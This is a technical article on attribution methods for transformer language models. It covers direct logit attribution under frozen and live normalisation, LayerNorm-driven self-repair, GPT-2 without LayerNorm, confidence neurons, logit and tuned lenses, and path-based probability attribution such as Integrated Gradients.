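| Layer 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | 4.0 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| Layer 2 | (7, 1) | 5 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sum | | | | 3.2 | −0.378 |

The live-scale scores sum to −0.378 instead of 3.2, so they can't serve as shares of the logit difference. Layer 1's score changes sign, although the layer writes straight along A's vector. Removing that write shortens the stream enough to reduce the divisor from 5 to 1, so layer 2's write against B counts five times as much. B's logit would then be −2 instead of −0.4, and A's would be 2 instead of 2.8. Layer 2 has the same score under both methods because $(7,1)$ and $(7,-1)$ are equally long.

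The example exaggerates the problem because it has only two coordinates and one write supplies most of the stream's length. In a real model, a single head usually has much less effect on that length. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that deleting one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, shortened the stream by around 5 percent.

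Even a small change in the divisor can matter, though, because it rescales the whole logit. Let $a$ be a write's frozen-scale score, $z$ the total being explained (leaving out fixed biases, which the division doesn't affect) and $s'$ the divisor after the removal. With $r = s/s'$, the definition above becomes

$$\mathrm{DE} = a - (r-1)(z-a).$$

The correction is proportional to the part of the total that the write did not supply. Suppose the total is 10 and removing a head makes the divisor slightly smaller, so that $r = 1.02$. A head with a frozen-scale score of 3 then has a direct effect of 2.86, but a head with a score of 0.1 has a direct effect of about −0.1. DLA therefore predicts the direct effect of removal least reliably for components with small scores, which most heads have on most prompts.

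Calculating the live-scale score needs no second forward pass. The program already has the final state and the write, so it only has to measure the length of their difference.

### Small changes instead of removal

One might hope to avoid the problem by shrinking each write slightly instead of removing it. The rate at which the total changes is then

$$a_l - z\,\frac{x_L \cdot w_l}{\lVert x_L\rVert^2}.$$

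The first term is the DLA score, and the second corrects for the write's effect on the stream's length. In the example, the rates are −0.384 for the embedding, −0.288 for layer 1 and 0.672 for layer 2, which sum to zero.

In a model with an RMSNorm readout, the dot products of each layer's write with the logit's gradient at the final state sum to zero, apart from any effect of the small constant that implementations add to the divisor. This is because scaling all the writes by the same factor only rescales the stream, which doesn't change the output of RMSNorm. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) proves the corresponding result for training, that the gradient of the loss has no component along the final state when a final normalisation is in place. Gradients at the final state therefore cannot by themselves divide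 the logit among the layers. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by accumulating gradients along a path from a baseline.

Some work drops the second term. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores attention heads in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3 models, assuming that the derivative of RMSNorm is close to a simple rescaling at each generated token. The paper calls this an approximation and checks it with a tuned lens, a learned correction for reading intermediate states. The assumption is reasonable for a write nearly at right angles to the final state, but the second term cancels much of the effect of a write that points along the final state.

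Freezing the normalisation may distort the ranking of heads less than their scores. If removing any head changed the divisor by the same factor, DLA and live-scale scores would put the heads in the same order. *Readout is not Recovery* (2026) ranked the dimensions of a vision-language model's final state by their relevance to recovering from corrupted images, before and after the final RMSNorm. The top 500 dimensions overlapped by about 94 percent and the top 1,280 by 97 percent. This is encouraging, but it concerns individual dimensions, whereas a layer's write spreads over all of them and can align with the residual stream.

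### Normalisation as a source of self-repair

When researchers disable part of a model, the output often changes less than the part's direct effect would suggest, which they call self-repair. Later layers can cause it by changing what they write, but Rushing and Nanda showed in 2024 that the final normalisation causes some of it even if no later layer responds.

They replaced a head's output with the output it had produced on unrelated text, a procedure called resample ablation. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the divisors before and after the replacement, and let $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ be the change in the head's frozen-scale score. For a head whose output reaches only the readout, the correct token's logit changes by

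$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

This follows from writing the new final state as the old one plus the change in the head's output. Dividing by $S'$ instead of $S$ multiplies both the original logit and the change in the head's score by $S/S'$. If $S'$ is smaller than $S$, this rescaling amplifies the original logit, which partly makes up for the loss of the head. Rushing and Nanda centred the logits, so a shift common to all tokens can't produce the effect.

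They measured $S/S'$ for one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M. They ran the model on a million tokens and kept the 2 percent on which the head had the largest direct effect. The ratio was above 1 on 90.66 percent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 98.75 percent when they replaced it with its average output, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. They tentatively suggest that a head with a large direct effect tends to write in the same direction as other components, so removing its output shortens the stream.

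The effect of the final normalisation is easy to isolate in Pythia, because the attention block and MLP block of each layer read the same input. Only the readout follows the last layer's heads, so only the normalisation can compensate when one is removed. Zeroing the output of one such head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct effect was positive. The reversal shown for layer 1 in the example therefore also occurs in a trained model.

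Rushing and Nanda also made a rough estimate, using models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, that normalisation accounts for possibly 30 percent of the self-repair of direct effects. For each token, they divided the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct effect and limited the result to between 0 and 100 percent, then averaged across tokens. Without these limits, a few tokens with tiny direct effects dominate the average. They point out that an average of 30 percent could also mean that normalisation more than makes up for the missing head in about 30 percent of cases and does little in the others. They recommend treating the number as a sign that the effect exists, and suggest freezing the normalisation or not replacing outputs with zeros when disabling components.

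Their models date from 2019 to 2023. More recent experiments measure related effects, but not the same quantity. Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) revisited GPT-2 Small, using sentences that the model must complete with the right one of two names. Three heads normally supply the name, and eight known backup heads become more important when those three are disabled. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their importance grew, first with ordinary normalisation and then with every divisor held at its original value.

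With the divisors frozen, the backup heads kept about 80 percent of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. The chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head rose from 0.941 to 0.983. On this task, then, normalisation adds a general increase that makes uninvolved heads appear to respond too, but it does not create the backup behaviour.

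Freezing can also make an intervention more damaging. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes models in which a few coordinates of the stream become extremely large, so that they account for much of the divisor. The experiment set four such coordinates to zero at the normalisations before the full-attention layers. This table gives average scores on four reading and question-answering benchmarks:

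| Model size | Intact | Zeroed, live divisor | Zeroed, frozen divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 28.9% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 47.1% | 28.9% | 22.3% |

Holding the divisor fixed prevented almost half of the loss in the smaller model but made the result worse on three of the four benchmarks in the larger one. These normalisations are inside the network, so the rescaled values pass through further attention and MLP blocks, and the readout formula can't be used to predict the outcome. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that freezing the divisor always makes an intervention milder or more faithful.

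### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

If the model itself divided by a constant, DLA and the live-scale direct effect would be identical. Baroni and colleagues made such models from all four sizes of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters). They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, its average over a batch of text, and fine-tuned the models to adapt.

Replacing every LayerNorm at once broke the models beyond recovery, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time. They started with the normalisations before the MLP blocks, moved on to those in the attention blocks and ended with the final normalisation. When fine-tuning GPT-2 Small for 300 steps, they made the first replacement at step 20 and the last at step 104. They also penalised variation in the stream's standard deviation between token positions, because a fixed divisor can't correct for it.

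As a control, they fine-tuned copies of the same models with LayerNorm intact. The table shows cross-entropy loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so lower is better) on a filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
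| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because fine-tuning alone also changes the loss. For GPT-2 Small, the difference of 0.065 means the typical probability of the correct token is about 6 percent lower. For GPT-2 XL, it is under 2 percent lower. Longer fine-tuning did not eliminate the difference.

The filter excludes text with tokens that never appeared in the fine-tuning data, such as certain control characters, and this hides one failure. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 because three sequences out of 10,000 contained tokens with losses in the millions. Without division to limit the size of the final state, an unfamiliar input can produce enormous logits.

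### The error of DLA in GPT-2 Small

Baroni and colleagues then tested how well DLA predicts the live-scale direct effect. They ran GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and calculated both scores for every attention head, using the logit of the correct next token. Their error measure is the average gap between the two scores as a percentage of the average size of the direct effect:

$$\mathrm{NMAE} = \frac{\sum_i |\mathrm{DLA}_i - \mathrm{DE}_i|}{\sum_i |\mathrm{DE}_i|}\times 100\%.$$

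The error was 49 percent in the original model (95 percent confidence interval 30 to 66 percent), 58 percent in the fine-tuned control, and zero in the model without LayerNorm. The zero confirms only that the implementation works, because $r$ is always 1 when the divisor is constant. The 49 percent error shows that freezing the scale can be a poor approximation to removing a component in a real model, even when the component is as small as a single head.

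That number pools all heads before dividing, so a head with a large effect and a small relative error counts together with many heads that have small effects and large relative errors. It doesn't mean that every head's score is off by half. The result also depends on which score is used. The gap equals $(r-1)(z-a)$, so it grows with the size of the total, and a raw logit can include a large amount common to all tokens. An analyst who uses a logit difference would have to measure the error again.

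Baroni and colleagues also expected LayerNorm to explain the errors of attribution patching. This method uses a single gradient to estimate the results of many activation patching experiments, in which researchers copy an internal state from one run of a model into another and measure how the output changes. They suspected LayerNorm because, as in the previous calculation, the gradient along the stream's own direction is zero.

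The two methods were compared on 480 name-completion prompts, with the residual stream patched before each layer. Removing LayerNorm did not improve accuracy. The average change across layers was −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082), where a positive number would have meant smaller errors. The remaining nonlinear parts, such as attention and the MLP blocks, are therefore the more likely cause of the errors.

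### Confidence neurons

Some components affect the output almost entirely by changing the divisor. In the worked example, the embedding has a DLA score of zero on the logit difference. Its only effect is to lengthen the stream, which shrinks the difference from 3.578 to 3.2 and so lowers the model's confidence in A.

Trained models contain neurons that do the same, known as confidence neurons or entropy neurons. The second name refers to the entropy of the output distribution, which is higher when the model spreads probability over more tokens. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), Stolfo and colleagues described these neurons in 2024 as a hedge that makes predictions less certain and so limits the loss when the model is wrong. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that they write in directions that the unembedding almost ignores. Researchers find them by looking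 in the last MLP block for neurons with large output weights that affect all logits nearly equally. DLA gives such a neuron a score close to zero on any logit difference, however strongly the neuron affects the probabilities.

Baroni and colleagues tested this explanation in GPT-2 Medium, with and without LayerNorm, by replacing the activations of the three strongest confidence neurons with their averages. In the original model, this lowered the entropy by more than 3 percent and changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. In the model without LayerNorm, it changed neither. The neurons in that model still had their characteristic weights, but they could no longer act through LayerNorm.

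The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. The disabled neurons explain only part of the difference between the models. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three of these neurons in the fine-tuned control for GPT-2 Small, its entropy matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but a difference of about 0.06 in loss remained.

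These neurons do not seem to explain every difference in confidence between models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions, and found largely the same confidence neurons with very similar weights in both, although the two differ in confidence. The comparison covers weights, so the neurons could still be more active in one version than in the other.

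### From the altered model to the original

Baroni and colleagues suggest that researchers could study a model without LayerNorm in place of the original, but advise caution because the two are not identical internally. Several of their results support the idea, since the altered models predict text almost as well as the originals, contain the same confidence neurons and gave similar results in the patching experiments.

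Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium also changes its internal behaviour, which makes the altered model a less reliable guide to the original. With LayerNorm, the residual stream at the first token position grows to a length of about 3,600, while in the altered model it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that direct at least 30 percent of their attention to the first token falls from 55 to 45 percent. Removing LayerNorm also disables the confidence neurons, so an exact attribution in the altered model can't measure what they contribute in the original.

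Results are similarly mixed for small transformers trained from scratch. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained models on arithmetic tasks with and without RMSNorm to study how computation divides between attention and MLP blocks. The broad patterns were the same with RMSNorm, but the differences between architectures were smaller. A finding about which type of block matters more may therefore carry over between models with and without RMSNorm, even if the size of the difference does not.

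Baroni and colleagues also softened their broader conclusion. In the preprint they wrote that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the NeurIPS workshop version (Baroni, Khara and colleagues, 2025), they wrote only that it is not essential for comparable performance once training is over. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because a model can rely on a component and still learn to do without it during fine-tuning.

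Kanavalau and colleagues found that without the final normalisation, a model that already ranks the correct token first can lower its loss simply by making all its logits larger, which is a reason to treat this normalisation differently from the others. This effect may contribute to the overconfidence that Baroni and colleagues saw. The penalty in the earlier procedure keeps the stream's scale similar across positions but does not fix its value. Kanavalau and colleagues added a penalty that ties the scale to a fixed value, and replaced the normalisations gradually and all together instead of one by one. On the filtered Pile, their fully normalisation-free versions of GPT-2 had losses from 2.400 for XL to 2.842 for Small, similar to or slightly better than those of Baroni and colleagues.

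Their preferred version, however, keeps the final normalisation because training is more stable that way. For attribution, this is the wrong normalisation to keep, because it enters the DLA formula for a layer's write and the internal ones don't. Frozen and live scales therefore still give different scores in this version.

To support a claim about the original model, an analyst can use the altered model to find candidate components, then calculate their live-scale direct effects in the original. If a head has a large positive score in the altered model but a negative direct effect in the original, fine-tuning may have changed what the head does, or the original's divisor may account for the difference. Comparing the head's frozen-scale scores in the two models helps separate these explanations, because those scores leave out the change in the divisor.

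## Why the sum fails for probabilities

A language model outputs probabilities, so it would be useful to know how much each layer contributed to a token's probability. In the two-layer example, DLA can divide the logit difference of 3.2 between the layers, but not the rise of 0.461 in A's probability, because the softmax is nonlinear. The calculations below keep the final normalisation's divisor frozen, except where noted, to isolate the effect of the softmax.

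### Factors with a shared denominator

Let $a_{l,t}$ be the DLA score of write $l$ for token $t$, with the embedding as write 0 and any bias included in it. The softmax exponentiates the sum of these scores, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

$$p_t = \frac{\prod_l e^{a_{l,t}}}{\sum_s \prod_l e^{a_{l,s}}}.$$

Each write therefore multiplies a token's unnormalised probability, $e^{z_t}$, by some factor. In the example, layer 1 changes only A's, by a factor of $e^{2.4} \approx 11$, and layer 2 changes only B's, by a factor of $e^{-0.8} \approx 0.45$.

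The denominator contains the factors of every write for every token. Layer 2 can therefore raise A's probability without changing A's logit, and the size of the rise depends on layer 1. With layer 1's write in the stream, layer 2's write raises A's probability by 0.044, from 0.917 to 0.961. Without layer 1's write, the same layer 2 write would raise it by 0.190, from 0.500 to 0.690.

With more than two tokens, the change in a token's probability also depends on which other tokens already have high logits. *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yu, 2023) gives an example with three tokens whose logits are 1, 2 and 3, which gives the third a probability of 0.67. Adding 1, 4 and 5 to the logits raises that probability to 0.88, while adding 4, 1 and 5 raises it to 0.95. Both writes add 5 to the third token's logit, but the first raises its probability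 less because it adds 4 to the stronger of the other two tokens.

### No score can depend on one write alone

Suppose there were a rule that gave each layer a score $g_l(w_l)$, which depended only on that layer's write, and that the scores always added up to the probability minus a constant:

$$p_t = c + \sum_l g_l(w_l).$$

If the probability were a sum of terms that each depended on only one write, changing one write would change the probability by the same amount whatever the other writes were. The mixed second derivative with respect to any two writes would therefore be zero.

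To see that it isn't, take two writes that affect only token $t$'s logit, adding $a_1$ and $a_2$ to it. If $R$ is the total of $e^{z_s}$ over all other tokens, then $p_t = e^{z_t}/(e^{z_t}+R)$, and differentiating twice gives

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial a_1} = p_t(1-p_t), \qquad \frac{\partial^2 p_t}{\partial a_1\,\partial a_2} = p_t(1-p_t)(1-2p_t).$$

The last expression is zero only when $p_t$ is exactly one half, so no such rule exists.

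The proof allows exact scores for probabilities only if a layer's score can depend on the other layers' writes. For instance, splitting the rise of 0.461 in proportion to the layers' scores on the logit difference gives 0.346 to layer 1 and 0.115 to layer 2. But if layer 2 had written nothing, layer 1 would have received 0.417 for the same write.

The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities stays additive, because it equals the logit difference. In the logarithm of a single probability, the shared denominator remains:

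$$\log p_t = \sum_l a_{l,t} - \log\sum_s e^{\sum_l a_{l,s}}.$$

For the two writes in the proof, the mixed second derivative of $\log p_t$ is $-p_t(1-p_t)$, which is never zero. But it is close to zero when the token is unlikely, because the token then contributes little to the denominator. Log probability is therefore nearly additive for writes that raise only the logit of an unlikely token, and becomes less additive as the token gains probability.

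### Saturation

Suppose A and B start with equal logits and two layers each add 2 to the logit difference. The first layer raises A's probability from 0.5 to 0.881, a gain of 0.381. The second raises it to 0.982, a gain of only 0.101. Swapping the layers would swap their gains, even though both add the same amount to the logit difference. The second layer gains less because little probability is left to gain, an effect known as saturation.

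If the logit difference had started at −4 instead, the gains would have been 0.101 and then 0.381. A write changes the probability most when it moves the difference through values near zero, where the two tokens are about equally likely.

The table compares several ways of scoring the two writes when the difference starts at zero.

| Measure | First write | Second write | Sum | Actual total change |
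|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the logit difference | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Rise in probability, adding the writes in order | 0.381 | 0.101 | 0.482 | 0.482 |
| Fall in probability on removing one write | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.202 | 0.482 |
| Gradient of the probability times the write | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.071 | 0.482 |
| Rise in log probability, adding the writes in order | 0.566 | 0.109 | 0.675 | 0.675 |

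### Removing one write at a time

A simple way to score a write is to subtract it from the final state and measure how far the probability of token $t$ falls. If $v$ is the write and $x$ is the rest of the final state, the score is $p(t \mid x+v) - p(t \mid x)$. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) starts its analysis from this quantity, and Yang and colleagues use it to describe the influence of a neuron.

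The score measures how much the prediction depends on a write when all the others are present, so it is low for layers whose writes are redundant. If the two layers above had each added 5 to the logit difference, either one could have raised A's probability from 0.5 to 0.993 by itself, yet removing either would lower the final probability by only 0.007. The scores can also sum to more than the total rise in probability. When the difference starts at −4 and each layer adds 2, removing either write lowers the probability by 0.381, so the scores sum to 0.762, although the two writes together raised the probability by only 0.482.

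Recomputing the readout's divisor can also change the sign of a layer's effect. With the new divisor, removing layer 1's write from the two-layer example leaves a logit difference of 4.0, so A's probability rises from 0.961 to 0.982.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measure a layer's total effect by skipping it and letting all later layers recompute. They record the distance between the old and new output distributions. This distance is never negative, so it shows that a layer matters to the prediction but not whether the layer made a particular token more likely.

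### Gradients and the case for stopping at the logit

One can also multiply each write by the gradient of the probability at the final state. The gradient estimates how the probability would respond to a small change in the write. With a frozen divisor, the score of layer $l$ is

$$p_t\left(a_{l,t} - \sum_s p_s\, a_{l,s}\right).$$

The bracket is the layer's contribution to the token's logit minus its probability-weighted average contribution to all logits, so any amount the layer adds equally to every logit cancels. For two tokens, the score is $p_A(1-p_A)$ times the layer's contribution to the logit difference.

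That factor is at most 0.25, and it falls to about 0.020 at a probability of 0.98 and 0.001 at 0.999. Gradient scores therefore almost vanish for confident predictions, where small changes have little effect. In the saturation example, the scores sum to 0.071, about 15 percent of the actual rise. In the two-token case, the layers keep their relative shares because the same factor multiplies every score. Using the gradient of the log probability removes the $p_t$ in front of the bracket, which helps for unlikely tokens, but the bracket still goes to zero as $p_t$ approaches one. With a live RMSNorm divisor, the gradient scores of all the writes, including the embedding, sum to zero for probabilities, as they do for logits.

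In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) attribute logits instead of probabilities, partly because of the vanishing gradient. Their method starts from a token's unembedding vector and works backward through the model. The rule they considered for the softmax relies on its gradient, so a confident prediction would leave almost nothing to distribute. They also argue that any error at the final softmax would spread through the whole network, since no linear route bypasses it. Inside an attention block, by contrast, the vectors that a head moves provide such a route.

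Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that this choice misses suppressive mechanisms, which work by lowering logits. In one test on name-completion prompts, they disabled the attention heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, then restored them in order of their scores. The probability of the correct name rose to more than 140 percent of its original value, then fell as opposing components returned. The researchers attribute the fall partly to the missed effects of lowering competing logits and partly to approximation errors.

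Much of this loss comes from explaining a single logit, not from stopping before the softmax. A component that lowers only the other name's logit, like layer 2 in the worked example, may score zero on the right name's logit, but it would count in the logit difference. Jantsch and colleagues propose a similar remedy, using what they call the logit residual as the target. They also mention temperature scaling, which could make a prediction less confident before the attribution passes through the softmax.

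### Increases in log probability

Yu and Ananiadou wanted a score that takes account of the existing state but still roughly adds up. They chose the increase in the token's log probability when a write joins the stream. For the output $v^l$ of the attention block in layer $l$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(v^l) = \log p(t \mid x_{l-1} + v^l) - \log p(t \mid x_{l-1}).$$

For the MLP block, the starting state also includes the attention output. The paper's equations apply the unembedding and softmax directly to these states, without the final normalisation.

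Yu's argument for the logarithm is that an increase in plain probability is unfair to lower layers. These layers act while the right token is still unlikely, so even a helpful write barely changes its probability. For example, suppose that three writes each add 4 to a logit difference that starts at −6:

| Write | Logit difference afterwards | Rise in probability | Rise in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
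| 1 | −2 | 0.117 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.762 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.117 | 0.12 |

In plain probability, the middle write gets most of the credit. In log probability, the early write gets almost its full 4 but the last write gets almost no credit, so taking the logarithm fixes the problem at low probabilities but not the saturation at high ones.

Yu and Ananiadou saw the same pattern in Llama-7B. They moved in 60 equal steps from the embedding to the final state and measured the correct token's probability at each point. On average, the log probability rose roughly in a straight line over the first 40 steps, and the plain probability rose that way over the last 20. In line with this, the neurons with the largest increases in plain probability were all in layers 23 to 31, while those with the largest increases in log probability came from layers 17 to 31.

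One test compared the two scores by setting the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons to zero on factual questions and measuring the probability of the correct token. In Llama-7B, the average probability fell from 21.5 percent to 9.2 percent with neurons chosen by the increase in log probability, and to 10.0 percent with neurons chosen by the increase in plain probability. In GPT-2 Large, it fell from 7.1 percent to 3.4 and 3.7 percent, respectively. The log probability score did slightly better in both models, but the test measures only how well a score finds important neurons, not whether the sizes of the scores are right.

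The scores of whole blocks add up exactly, because each block's score starts from the state where the previous one ended. The scores of neurons within a block add up only approximately, because every neuron's score starts from the same state. In Llama-7B, the scores of the MLP blocks sum to 1.74 on questions about languages, but those of their neurons sum to 2.5, over 40 percent more. On questions about months, the totals are closer, at 3.05 and 2.8. Much of each neuron total is also left after large positive and negative scores cancel. On the language questions, the positive scores alone sum to 77.4.

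A block's score is the difference between the logit-lens readings before and after the block writes to the residual stream. The score can be no more meaningful than those readings, which are often unreliable in early layers.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Each logit-lens reading reflects all the writes up to that layer, so adding the readings over layers counts the same writes repeatedly. In the two-layer example, a third layer that wrote nothing would increase the sum by 0.961 without changing the prediction.

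In the original post on the method, *interpreting GPT* (2020), nostalgebraist found that the early layers of GPT-2 gave nonsense or simple guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. A reasonable guess usually appeared by the middle of the network, and later layers refined it. The post warns that the lens captures only part of the information in the stream. When a prompt used the word "plasma" and then repeated the phrase leading up to it, the model predicted the word correctly, but "plasma" ranked low until the last few layers. The model must have kept the information in a form the readout could not decode.

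A model need not store its intermediate results in the format the readout uses. As nostalgebraist points out, each layer could rotate the stream before doing anything else, which would preserve all the information but make the lens produce nonsense. The residual connections make such rotations unlikely, since a layer that writes little leaves the stream almost unchanged, but smaller shifts in format are common.

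In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) describe the logit lens as setting all remaining writes to zero. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice if those writes have a nonzero average, because the readout may rely on that average. They measured the resulting bias by comparing the lens's average prediction over a large amount of text with the model's own. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia-160M and the far larger Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token.

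Their alternative, the tuned lens, adjusts the state before applying the readout:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(x_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l x_l + b_l).$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$. These are trained to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final distribution, while the model itself stays unchanged. In the models tested, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better.

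The choice of lens affects how much each layer appears to contribute. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied both lenses to 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model and measured how often the top prediction was correct:

| Stage | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

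With the logit lens, 74 percent of the improvement comes after layer 6, compared with 56 percent with the tuned lens. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the steps by which a model completes a phrase with "worst" become visible about six layers earlier with the tuned lens than with the logit lens.

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit lens to measure how close the stream is to a state from which the readout could produce the answer directly, whereas the tuned lens estimates what the state will lead to after further processing. Part of a high tuned-lens reading may therefore reflect computation that happens only in later layers.

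The Jacobian lens, a newer method, handles those later layers differently. It multiplies a layer's state by a matrix that describes how final states respond to small changes at that layer, averaged over many contexts (*U-Space*, 2026), but the result is still a level.

### Lenses in recent studies of depth

Several recent studies use lenses to examine what the later layers of large models contribute. Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. From about the middle of the network, the lens's predictions moved steadily closer to the final distribution. At about the same depth, the writes became smaller relative to the stream, and skipping a layer began to have little effect on later tokens. They conclude that the second half of the network mainly refines the current prediction. The sizes of the writes and the effects of skipping layers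 support this conclusion without relying on the lens, since measuring them requires no readout of intermediate states. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar pattern in protein models, where the top prediction is often settled well before the last layer and later layers mostly adjust the confidence.

Claims about early layers depend more on the lens. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens on four models in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* and concluded that early layers predict common tokens. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Nearly 80 percent of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. The logit lens instead showed mostly rare tokens in early layers, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its failure to decode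 those layers.

The common tokens might come from the tuned lens itself. To test this, a lens was trained with the word "the" at a thousandth of its usual weight, and "the" was still the second most frequent early prediction. This counts against a simple training bias, but it covers only one token. A lens that receives a state with little useful information does best by predicting the model's average output, which favours common tokens. The early predictions may therefore show only that the state contains little information about the next token, not that the model has made a guess.

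For multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues have evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. The tuned lens suggested that models first gather the valid options, such as A to D, and later choose between them. To check this, they copied an intermediate state from a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter after a copy at an early layer, but switched to a sentiment word after a copy at a late layer. The switch came at about the depth that the lens predicted in three of the four models, but not in Llama3-8B.

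Other researchers limit what they infer from early readings. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) uses the logit lens only on the last ten layers and treats the results as evidence of what the readout can decode, not of what causes the output. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model uses may never rank highly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise calls the logit lens correlational rather than causal.

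Curth and colleagues found that logit lens readings can also fall near the end of a network. They gave models short family stories and asked how two people were related. In all the models, the logit lens gave family words a high probability from about two-thirds of the way through, but in almost all, that probability dipped in the final layers. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the top prediction on the longest stories was correct up to 50 percent of the time at intermediate layers but only 10 percent at the last layer, where the model often predicted a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect the unfamiliar prompt format was partly responsible. An attribution method should give the last layers negative scores for such declines. A method that looks only for the first layer where the right answer appears would miss them.

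## Exact probability attributions along a path

A layer's score can't depend only on its own write if the scores are to sum to a probability. Path methods instead keep every write as the model computed it and add the writes gradually, from a baseline to the final state, crediting each write with the change in probability it causes along the way. The scores always sum to the total change, but different paths between the same baseline and final state can give very different scores.

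### Completeness from the gradient theorem

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the readout gives a chosen token when it receives the vector $x$. Multiply each write $w_l$ by a factor $c_l(\alpha)$ that rises from 0 to 1 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The state on the way from the embedding to the final state is then

$$x(\alpha) = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} c_l(\alpha)\, w_l .$$

By the chain rule, the probability changes at a rate that splits into one term per layer. The score of layer $l$ is its own term, accumulated over the whole path:

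$$A_l = \int_0^1 \nabla f(x(\alpha)) \cdot w_l\; c_l'(\alpha)\, d\alpha .$$

Adding up the scores puts the terms back together, so

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} A_l = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} f(x(\alpha))\, d\alpha = f(x_L) - f(x_0).$$

The last step applies the gradient theorem, which extends the fundamental theorem of calculus to curves. The theorem holds for any smooth function, so the softmax can stay in place and the divisor of the final normalisation can change along the path.

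If the output is a logit and the divisor is frozen, the gradient is the same everywhere, so every path gives the DLA scores. The choice of path matters for probabilities because their gradient changes along the path.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, also consider averages over several paths, which are complete because every path has the same total. They disprove, as stated, a claim by Sundararajan and colleagues that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity and two other conditions. The claim relied on a theorem from economics about sharing costs, which assumes that costs never fall as demand grows and that nobody's share is negative, and neither assumption holds for neural networks. Lundstrom and colleagues prove a corrected version for smooth functions. It adds the axiom that scores can't be negative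 when the function never decreases on the way from the baseline. The only methods that satisfy all the conditions are then averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction.

### Three routes

Telescoping attribution adds the writes one at a time, in the order in which the model computed them. While one write grows, the others stay fixed, so the layer's score is simply

$$A_l = f(x_l) - f(x_{l-1}).$$

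Each step starts and ends at a state that the model actually had. But a layer's score depends on its place in the order, which is why the earlier of the two equal writes in the saturation example received a higher score.

Integrated Gradients scales up all the writes together, so that every factor equals $\alpha$. With a frozen divisor, the score of layer $l$ for token $t$ is

$$A_l = \int_0^1 p_t(\alpha)\left(a_{l,t} - \sum_s p_s(\alpha)\, a_{l,s}\right) d\alpha ,$$

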